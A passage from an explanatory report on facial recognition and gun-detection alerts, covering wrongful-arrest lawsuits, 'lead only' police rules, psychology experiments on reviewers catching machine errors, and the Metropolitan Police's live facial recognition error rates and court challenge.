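Reno had no written policy on facial recognition, but a settled custom can count as policy. Jager testified that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as a means of identification. That testimony may help Killinger more against the city than against Jager. The city's lawyers indicated in filings that police considered the casino's software "so reliable" that officers would ask the Peppermill to help identify suspects. This makes Jager's conduct look more reasonable, but it also suggests that the department as a whole followed the practice.

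Under *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), Killinger's claim about training requires him to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which is a higher bar than ordinary carelessness. Plaintiffs usually do this by proving that a city knew of similar violations and still did not train its officers. Killinger alleges that poor training contributed to "thousands of unlawful arrests", according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others* (Conneller, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he asked for the identities of 168 other people whom the casino's software had flagged.

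Many of those 168 may really have been on the casino's list, but Killinger's argument could still hold, because probable cause depends on what an officer knew at the time. If a match alone does not establish probable cause, an arrest based only on a match is unlawful even when the match is correct. Killinger would still have to show that officers made such arrests and that the city knew about them.

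Killinger must also show that training would have made a difference. Jager gave him useful evidence by saying, after attending a training session on facial recognition, that he would not make the same decision again. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, now support Killinger (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit*). In October 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) identified training as the issue that would decide whether the city was liable. The case is still pending.

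### Why makers are rarely defendants

Osorio is suing a detective, Lipps is suing a detective and a city, and Killinger is suing an officer and a city after settling with the casino. Their claims concern how people acted on a match, and the companies that made the software are not defendants. The public does not know which company made the software used in Reno.

Dillon's lawyers knew that the Florida system police used to find him runs algorithms from Idemia, a French biometrics company. The ACLU's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office operates the system, as a defendant, but not Idemia. The amended complaint also drops the sheriff, leaving only the police who handled the case and the bodies responsible for them.

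Section 1983 covers people who act with the state's authority, and selling software to a police force does not usually meet that test. A claimant would normally have to sue the maker for negligence or under product liability law. But a search tool that returns a list of lookalikes has done what the maker said it would do, so the claimant would struggle to identify a defect. Makers commonly tell customers to treat results as leads, and can then blame an officer who did not. US product liability law also developed mainly around physical injury and damaged property, so it is poorly suited to wrongful arrests. A claimant who can sue an officer whose city will pay the damages has little reason to sue the maker.

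Omnilert is more exposed to liability because it sold human monitoring along with its software. A similar case against the maker of a face search tool would probably have to concern what the officer saw on the screen. If the Peppermill's software did report a 100% match, Killinger could argue that the display encouraged Jager's mistake and that a plain warning would have cost the maker almost nothing.

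### The value of a lead

Police have good reason to want these searches, since a detective with a clear picture of an unidentified person may have no other lead. James O'Neill, then New York City's police commissioner, wrote in the New York Times in 2019 that his detectives had requested 7,024 searches in 2018, which produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. Nearly three-quarters of the requests produced no possible match, which suggests that the department's examiners were rejecting most of what the software offered. Police can also point out that eyewitnesses and anonymous tips are often wrong, yet nobody proposes to ignore them.

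The fifteen known wrongful arrests are a minimum, because defendants often never learn that police used facial recognition. The 998 arrests in one city in one year far outnumber them, but O'Neill's figures do not show how many of those people were innocent. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler describe how Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail on a warrant from Maryland, where she had never been. Police had concealed from the court that they relied on a facial recognition match.

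Even a short detention can cause financial and personal harm. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports that a wrongful arrest in Jacksonville cost a 38-year-old man $45,000 and that a court order temporarily separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained.

Police would keep most of the benefit of facial recognition if they treated a match only as a lead. Detectives can use a ranked list to decide whom to investigate, but evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as phone records, fingerprints or a bank statement, is much better at separating a culprit from a lookalike. Such checks take time, and asking a suspect for an alibi can prompt a guilty person to flee. These are serious concerns in a murder case where the suspect may kill again, but much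 less so when someone is accused of passing a bad cheque or of once falling asleep in a casino.

### Florence already had a "lead only" rule

According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police policy treated a match as only an investigative lead, which could not establish a suspect's identity by itself. If his other allegations are true, Kilmer ignored a sound policy. Detroit adopted a similar rule in 2019, but its officers still arrested Woodruff in 2023.

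The Detroit case shows the weakness of a rule against relying on a match alone. An officer can satisfy the rule by adding almost any other evidence, including a line-up that the match has already contaminated.

Weak enforcement is another problem. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023) included a template policy for police forces, with a disclaimer that it did not increase an employee's civil liability or create a higher duty of care. The revised template (Kentucky League of Cities, 2025) limits the consequences of a violation to internal discipline or criminal charges. Federal courts similarly hold that breaking a police department's rule does not by itself violate the Constitution. Osorio may be able to use Florence's policy to show that Kilmer knew a match was not enough, but he cannot win damages under Section 1983 merely by proving that Kilmer broke the policy.

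Kentucky also regulates the technology through *An Act relating to use of facial recognition technology*, which the state legislature passed in 2022, two years before Osorio's arrest. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has evaluated. It leaves blank the minimum accuracy that the software must achieve in every demographic group. These are sensible requirements for choosing software, but better software still returns lookalikes, and Kilmer could not have determined from an accuracy figure whether Osorio was at the bank.

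Many policies also focus on a police department's own searches, but Heck's lead came from another department and Jager's from a casino. A rule that covers only the person who runs the software would miss both cases, so policies need to bind whoever makes the arrest or asks for the warrant.

Unless the officer applying for a warrant discloses the match, the judge cannot check whether police followed the "lead only" rule. In *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio case about a 2024 killing in Cleveland, a state intelligence group ran an image from a shop's video through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. Police then applied for a search warrant without disclosing this, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns*. Dillon alleges that police in his case also omitted evidence in his favour from their application. A "lead only" rule probably works best when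 the officer has to describe the search, its result and the independent evidence to someone who can refuse the warrant.

### The Detroit settlement and state laws

Detroit agreed to much stricter rules in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit and paid him $300,000. The main terms were:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
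- Police may not put a person whom the software has suggested in a line-up without independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on line-ups fixes the weakness that Woodruff's case exposed by requiring police to have other evidence before they show a witness the picture. The audit could find wrongful arrests that nobody had complained about. The federal court also kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years, which it would not have over an internal policy.

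State laws in Washington (2020) and Alabama (2022) bar police from using a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 goes further by requiring additional, independently obtained evidence. ID Tech reported in November 2026 that a New Jersey legislative committee had advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

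Under a limit on warrants, a judge, not the detective who wants the arrest, checks the evidence before the arrest, when the check can still prevent the harm. Such a limit could have helped Osorio and Lipps, but not Killinger, because Jager arrested him at the casino without a warrant.

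## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

Anyone who checks an alert, whether a remote analyst, a detective or a judge, has to notice when it is wrong. The reviewers in Baltimore County saw within two minutes that the Kenwood alert showed no gun, while the police officer in Reno trusted a casino's software over a driving licence. Psychologists have measured how often people catch such errors. Most of their evidence comes from radar operators, airport screeners, radiologists and volunteers comparing photographs of faces, not from camera control rooms.

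### Attention during a long session

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and report its occasional jumps of two steps. Their performance dropped after about half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes.

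Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, questioned whether this decline happens in real work. They found only four real-world studies among more than 600 in the literature. Their own study followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They also raised fewer false alarms, calling back 4.66% of women at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case. However, these experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, which a reviewer handling live alerts usually cannot do.

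European rules limit continuous X-ray screening at airports to 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. Over four months the two groups inspected 436,512 images, and software had added test weapons to some of them. At low and average workloads, screeners in the longer sessions caught test weapons as reliably at the end as at the beginning. When images came quickly, these screeners sped up and missed more as time passed. In a 2016 study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of test weapons at first but 87% after half an hour.

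Mackworth's observers resembled a guard watching a wall of quiet screens. Detection software takes over that job, so a ZeroEyes analyst does not have to watch an empty corridor for hours. Fading attention matters more for people who must spot a fault without any prompt, such as the supervisor of a patrol robot. For reviewers who respond to alerts, the airport results suggest that a fast queue is a bigger problem than a long shift.

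### Targets that almost never appear

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Training does not seem to remove the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that Wolfe later gave newly trained airport screeners several sets of X-rays, and they found threats more reliably in a set that contained many. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that breast cancer specialists missed 30% of a group of cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues,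 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no measurable difference between professionals and novices. People could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much rarity makes people miss targets. Many tell participants after every image whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this makes people even more reluctant to report a rare target. Reviewers of security alerts seldom get immediate feedback. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished. But the experiments could also understate the effect, because most used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and guns in schools are far rarer. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal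 items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Reviewers are more likely to miss whatever is rare in their queue. Fewer than one in a hundred of the Omnilert alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools needed police, so a reviewer there would get used to rejecting alerts and might dismiss a real gun. If a facial recognition system has a strict threshold and most of its alerts are correct, false matches are rare, and the reviewer gets used to approving alerts. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, participants missed nearly half of the mismatched faces when 10% of pairs were mismatches, compared with a quarter when 50% were.

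### How a machine's answer shifts judgement

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured automation bias by asking 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge whether each of 12 difficult pairs of faces showed one person or two. Most also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

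| Label shown | Different people judged the same | Same person correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before the volunteers called them a match, but did not measurably weaken the volunteers' ability to tell faces apart. A false "same person" label raised the error rate from 19% to 25%, so removing its influence would have prevented only about a quarter of the errors. The rest came from the difficulty of comparing strangers' faces.

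These figures give a rough idea of what a reviewer adds. Take the earlier example of a system that raises ten alerts, eight of them false, and suppose the reviewer performs like Howard and colleagues' volunteers when they saw a "same person" label. The reviewer would pass two of the eight false alerts and, on average, 1.4 of the two correct ones. The false share of alerts would fall from 80% to about 58%, but the responder would still be more likely than not to stop the wrong person. The reviewer would also reject more than a quarter of the correct matches.

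A more recent experiment used advice that was usually right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After answering, participants saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

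The system's advice raised the participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was correct and 138 times when it was wrong. But they would have scored 92.3% if they had accepted every verdict. They were both too trusting and too sceptical, adopting some of the system's errors and overruling many of its correct answers.

Participants were most easily swayed when they were unsure. When the system was wrong, those who had been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, similarly found that an algorithm's decision had more influence when masks hid part of the face. Blurred stills from shop cameras, which are often the best images detectives have, probably have the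 same effect.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Neither 25% nor 78.9% is a good forecast for a particular control room. The face-matching volunteers were mostly untrained, and nobody was jailed because of their errors. They also saw only two photographs, whereas a security reviewer may be able to check another camera or call the school. But the reviewer may also be working at night with other duties. Experience alone may not help much. Hua and colleagues note that many people who match faces professionally do no better than novices, although highly trained facial examiners do.

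Participants also judged every pair, including those the software had called different, whereas a reviewer of alerts sees only the pairs it has flagged. The reviewer's job is to remove false alerts from this small and difficult set, so the comparison with the software's 92.3% accuracy is weaker evidence against human review than it looks. An operator willing to lose some correct alerts may benefit from a reviewer who is less accurate overall than the software.

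The direction of the biases is better established than their size. Working specialists, like students, have trouble spotting rare targets, and several teams have found that an algorithm's answer influences people comparing faces. An operator should therefore expect these errors and measure how often its own reviewers make them.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The technology policy scholar Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, an ability people have not shown. A government can then adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard, without fixing the algorithm or asking whether it should use one. If someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor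 can blame the reviewer, who had little control over whether the algorithm was fixed or used.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He wants the public to be able to examine and approve both before the system goes live. He does not propose removing the reviewers.

The experiments only partly support his premise, because reviewers catch many errors even though they miss many others. Without Omnilert's monitoring staff, for example, Baltimore County would have received about 25 times as many alerts. A school that has already bought the software is much better off with those reviewers.

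Green's argument is stronger for the decision to buy. A school board may accept software that is nearly always wrong on the grounds that a human will check it, and may never ask how often the human is wrong. His claim about blame is harder to test in a laboratory, though the "lead only" warnings from facial recognition companies are consistent with it. The best reply to Green is to improve the reviewers' work and publish the results, but the evidence for the usual ways of improving it is uneven.

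### Evidence for the remedies

Showing people a system's similarity score instead of only its verdict can reduce bias without making them better at the task. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of them mismatches, with advice from a real system that got every pair right. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity scores, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The advice helped both groups to about the same extent, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". Their confidence also rose as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones, while those who saw the score were more cautious when it was close to the threshold.

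Reviewers may misread a 90% score as a 90% chance that the alert is correct. The display should probably show how far the score is above the threshold and how often past alerts with similar scores were wrong. Another option is to hide the software's answer from the reviewer and combine it statistically with the reviewer's independent judgement. Hua and colleagues cite research in which this method beat both the human and the algorithm. It is hard to apply to alerts, though, because reviewers know the software has flagged everything in their queue.

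*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that many airports test screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners therefore see more targets, learn whether they caught them and leave a record of their performance. In a study by Wolfe's team, airport screeners stayed more alert when threats became rare again after a set with many threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes another study in which the team tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms.

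Testing a reviewer of security alerts would require planting both false alerts to reject and staged guns or genuine matches to approve. The operator must ensure that test alerts never leave the review screen, since the Kenwood case showed how easily people can act on an alert after it has been cancelled. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study screened every bag with a planted weapon a second time, so that the fake could not hide a real one.

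Good results on planted images do not guarantee that the whole system works. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which airport staff missed more than 70% of mock weapons, a far worse result than in the 2016 study of planted images. So gun-detection cameras also need walk-through tests with a replica gun.

Adding a second reviewer may not help, since pairing searchers was one of the six remedies that failed in Wolfe's study. In breast screening, two experts read each case independently, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its full title that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over this double reading. Independence matters because Howard and colleagues' volunteers were swayed just as much by another person's verdict as by a computer's, so an analyst who sees that a colleague has already "verified" an image isn't giving a fresh opinion.

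Requiring two reviewers to agree lets through fewer false matches but rejects more true ones. If each reviewer passes 25% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass only about 6%. But if each recognises 72% of true matches, both will approve only about 52% of them. In practice, two people often find the same lookalike convincing, so the reduction in false matches would be smaller.

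Evidence for rotating staff at fixed intervals is weak. In *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2019) found that security officers who took breaks during an hour of simulated screening performed no differently from those who did not. US airport screeners have worked under a 30-minute limit, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish where it came from. Buser and colleagues suggest that European regulators consider a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. Since performance in their study fell only when screeners were busy, an operator would do better to bring in another reviewer when the queue speeds up than to replace one every 20 minutes.

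Warning people about automation bias may do little on its own. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help overseers "remain aware" of it. But in an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, participants followed the labels on pairs of faces even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the operator controls the organisational causes of the bias, while the awareness duty falls on the maker.

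Authority to refuse is one of those organisational conditions. None of these experiments tested it, because the participants were free to disagree with the software. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists the power to intervene among the requirements for effective oversight, alongside knowledge of the system, self-control and the right intentions. The Reno arrest shows why this authority matters, since the officer raised the conflict with his sergeant before making the arrest.

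### What an operator can measure

Workload is the easiest requirement to check. The operator should record how many alerts each reviewer handles in the busiest minutes, because a daily average hides the peaks. If five alerts reach a reviewer together and each takes 20 seconds, the last one waits 80 seconds. The 5.4 images a minute figure comes from X-ray screening and should not become a limit for cameras. An operator can find its own limit by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in quiet and busy periods.

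A plan for peaks also protects against sabotage. Ditz and colleagues warn that attackers can target oversight itself, for example by overloading its computer systems or bribing or threatening the people who do it. Someone could also set off many false alerts to delay the review of a real one. The operator needs to decide in advance who takes the overflow and what happens to alerts nobody reviewed.

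Extra time per alert makes only a small difference to accuracy. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who had the system's help were 79.8% accurate when they saw the faces for ten seconds and 77.6% accurate when they saw them for two. A few more seconds do little harm when police are looking for a shoplifter but can do serious harm during a shooting, so a single minimum viewing time for every system would make little sense. Logging the time is still useful, because a reviewer who approves most alerts within a second is probably not checking them.

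The most informative measure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, with separate figures for false alerts they should reject and real threats they should approve. Separate figures are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The test also needs enough cases to give a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, but with 180 out of 200, the range is 85% to 94%. Testing each reviewer on 200 cases is feasible over a few months, since the screeners who worked longer sessions in Buser and colleagues' study each saw an average of 287 planted weapons.

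Finally, the operator should measure whether a reviewer's decision to cancel an alert takes effect. It can run a drill and time how long the cancellation takes to reach the responders. At Kenwood, Baltimore County's reviewers would have scored well on accuracy, but the district would have failed this drill.

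## Live facial recognition in London and the regulator Britain proposes

Baltimore County learned how few of its gun alerts needed police only after state investigators counted them. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes its own count of live facial recognition errors in London. In the year to September 2025, fewer than one alert in 200 was false. When British Transport Police tried the technology at London railway stations, the software made mistakes at about the same rate per face as the Met's, but the only alert it produced was wrong.

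### From watchlist to stop

The Met's current policy took effect on 11 September 2024. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court ruling that upheld the policy, describes the procedure in detail. An officer who wants to use the cameras applies in writing to an authorising officer, who must refuse if the deployment would be disproportionate. The policy allows three uses: policing a hotspot for crime or missing persons, protecting a public event or critical infrastructure, and finding someone whom specific intelligence places in the area.

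Police then compile a watchlist. At a crime hotspot, the list can include people wanted by the courts, people suspected of serious crimes or of offences common in that area, and people under certain court orders. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the lists ranged from 13,419 to 19,199 entries. Police must delete each list within 24 hours.

The cameras film a small area where they can capture reliable images of faces, and the software compares each face with the watchlist. The Met raised its threshold for an alert from 0.60 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July 2024. These thresholds cannot be compared with those of 45 to 60 in the National Physical Laboratory's tests of Corsight, because the meaning of a score depends on the product. If there is no match, the software deletes the person's template immediately and blurs their face on the officers' screens. The Met keeps the blurred footage for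 up to 31 days.

After an alert, specially trained officers compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. The officer who reviews an alert can therefore also be the one who responds to it, as with a guard at a walk-through scanner. Under the policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop and is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, search or detention. A commander can suspend or end the deployment at any time.

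### Fixed cameras in Croydon

The Metropolitan Police usually runs live facial recognition from a van that carries the cameras and computers. From October 2025 to March 2026 it tried fixed cameras, mounted on lampposts and other street furniture at either end of Croydon's high street, in south London. According to the Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, staff monitored the video remotely, and the cameras ran only when officers were on the ground to respond.

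Police arrested 173 wanted people in 24 operations. Arrests averaged one every 35 minutes, so the cameras must have run for only about 100 hours in six months, or roughly four hours per operation. The Met also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls by 21%. The arrests may have contributed to this, but crime can fall for many other reasons, and the Met did not compare Croydon with a similar high street without cameras.

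Fixed cameras change the oversight in two ways. A remote reviewer has to get a correction to officers in the street, the step that failed at Kenwood High School. The cameras also film the same shoppers and residents repeatedly, so the software may keep flagging an innocent person who resembles someone on the watchlist. In the pilot, it raised only one false alert while more than 470,000 people walked past, and officers soon let the person it had flagged go.

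### Why a rare error can be every alert

In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned 3,147,436 faces. The software raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false:

- False alert rate = 10 ÷ 3,147,436 = 0.00032%, or one false alert per roughly 315,000 faces
- False share of alerts = 10 ÷ 2,077 = 0.48%, or one alert in 208

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten. The human check therefore removed some of the errors, though ten cases are too few to estimate how reliable it is. Police also cannot be certain that an alert was false if nobody stopped the person.

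The deployments led to 962 arrests, fewer than half the number of alerts. A correct alert identifies the right person but doesn't necessarily give police grounds to arrest them. The watchlist includes people officers want to check, such as registered sex offenders under court-imposed conditions. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police used the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaches.

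British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest stations, and the software raised one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology. The rate of false alerts per face scanned was close to the Met's, but the share of alerts that were false was 100%.

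The two results are compatible because the false share depends on how many wanted people walk past as well as on how often the software errs. Let *p* be the proportion of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *s* the chance that the software flags one of them, and *f* the chance that it flags someone who is not on the list. Then:

False share of alerts = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

The numerator counts false alerts per face scanned, and the denominator adds correct alerts. Almost nobody in a crowd is on the list, so 1 − *p* is very close to 1 and the formula simplifies to *f* ÷ (*f* + *sp*). For the Met, *f* was 3.2 per million faces and *sp* was 657 per million, which gives 0.48%. At the stations, *sp* was zero, so the formula becomes *f* ÷ *f*, which is 100% however small *f* is.

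The table keeps the Met's false alert rate and changes only the number of correct alerts.

| Correct alerts per million faces | False alerts per million faces | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 657 (the Met's figure) | 3.2 | 0.48% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 0 | 3.2 | 100% |

Under the conditions in the table's first row, an officer has good reason to think the person in front of them is the one on the list, but under those in the fourth row, the same software with the same settings is wrong three times out of four. Police forces that expand from crime hotspots to quieter places will get a larger share of false alerts, so the share measured at the best sites is a poor guide to other sites. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales. Forces would give their officers more useful information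 if they published the share of false alerts for each kind of location.

At the Met's rate, British Transport Police would have had about 217 correct alerts, so chance alone does not explain why they had none. The watchlist may have been short or contained few people who use those stations, or wanted people may have seen the signs and avoided the cameras. The software may also have missed wanted people who passed the cameras, which only a test with police staff on the watchlist could reveal.

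The two false alert rates may differ more than they appear to, because each is based on few false alerts. One false alert in 330,000 faces is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 59,000 to one in 13 million. The Met's ten false alerts still leave a range from about one in 171,000 to one in 656,000.

### What the stricter threshold may have cost

The false alert rate also depends on the threshold and the size of the watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 tests of the Met's software at a threshold of 0.60, a watchlist of 10,000 people produced one false alert per 6,000 faces, and a watchlist of 1,000 produced one per 60,000.

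Holgate and Farbey's judgment gives the Met's results from January to 10 September 2024, during which the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.64. There was one false alert per 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. Over the next year, the rate of false alerts per face was about nine times lower. The same figures imply that correct alerts also fell, from about one per 720 faces to one per 1,520.

Some of that fall may consist of wanted people whom the stricter threshold missed. But the Met also narrowed its watchlist rules in September 2024 and may have sent the vans to different places. Without a count of missed detections, nobody can say how many more wanted people the stricter threshold missed. The improvement may well have justified any extra misses, since a wanted person who walks past one camera can still be caught another way.

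The Metropolitan Police does not appear to have published a newer annual report. Its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025, and more than 2,100 arrests since the technology came into use. Big Brother Watch says 4.2 million faces were scanned that year. With either figure, the false alert rate stayed close to the annual report's.

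### Eight Black people among ten false alerts

Eight of the ten people the software wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether ten cases are too few depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. The exact share is unknown because the software deletes the data of everyone it does not match. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, a Green Party politician who wants the Met to stop using the technology, reports that over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations. One of these was Thornton Heath, where 40% of the population was Black.

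If 40% of the people scanned were Black and the software were equally likely to flag any passer-by wrongly, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people would be about 1.2%. The 40% figure is probably too high for London as a whole. At 13.5%, the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census, the chance would be less than one in 200,000. It would reach 5%, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, only if about half of the people scanned were Black. The small sample therefore does not by itself make the imbalance insignificant, though the Met may have used a different comparison, such as the ethnicity of people on its watchlists.

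Even if chance is an unlikely explanation, the figures don't show that the software is biased. A false alert requires a lookalike on the watchlist. If Black people are overrepresented on the list, Black passers-by will have more potential lookalikes, and the software will wrongly flag them more often even if it compares every pair of faces equally well.

Tests with volunteers and a fixed watchlist can separate the software's contribution from the list's. According to the Met's evidence in court, the laboratory's 2023 study found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. That is reassuring, but errors at a strict threshold are so rare that a small test could easily miss a real difference. The Met could also estimate the crowd's ethnic makeup by having observers count a sample of passers-by, without keeping anyone's biometric data.

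The right remedy depends on the cause, since better software will not correct an unbalanced watchlist. The cause matters less to the people stopped. Whatever it was, if 40% of those scanned were Black, a Black passer-by was six times as likely as other passers-by to set off a false alert.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. Thompson, who is Black, volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of gangs and violence. The software matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

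The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, but they questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos, although he had shown them several identity documents. They let him go after checking what the Police National Computer held on his brother.

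Software that compares faces will sometimes confuse brothers, so the alert was an understandable mistake. The human check partly worked, because the officers noticed that something was wrong, but they continued the stop. They treated the match as a reason for Thompson to prove who he was, when they could have checked his brother's record at once. The officers also needed a clear rule on what evidence is enough to let someone go, because training them to spot bad matches would not have fixed this alone.

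### The precedent from South Wales

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met in the High Court in May 2024. They relied on *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal found another force's use of live facial recognition unlawful.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The police may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law", which requires published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In *Bridges*, the court found that the South Wales policies left too much discretion to individual officers. One watchlist category covered anyone about whom police wanted intelligence, and no document set criteria for where police could place the cameras. The court also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race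 or sex.

*Bridges* was less helpful to people whom the cameras scan but do not flag. The court considered the effect on each of them negligible, and said it carried no more weight because many others were affected too. On that reasoning, even scanning three million people is not a serious intrusion merely because of the number. Someone like Thompson, whom police stopped, therefore has a much stronger argument that a deployment was disproportionate.

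### The narrow question in Thompson and Carlo

The Met reviewed its policy after the claim began and replaced it in September 2024. In December it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants withdrew their challenge to the old policy. The rest of the case concerned the new policy, which was not in force when police stopped Thompson.

The claimants argued that the Met's new policy still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put live facial recognition cameras. They made the same argument under Articles 10 and 11, which protect free expression and assembly, because Carlo had stayed away from protests and events where police planned to use the technology. They did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle, or that the Met's use of it was disproportionate.

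Much of the dispute was about crime hotspots. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. The policy also lets police rely on "operational experience", which the claimants considered too subjective.

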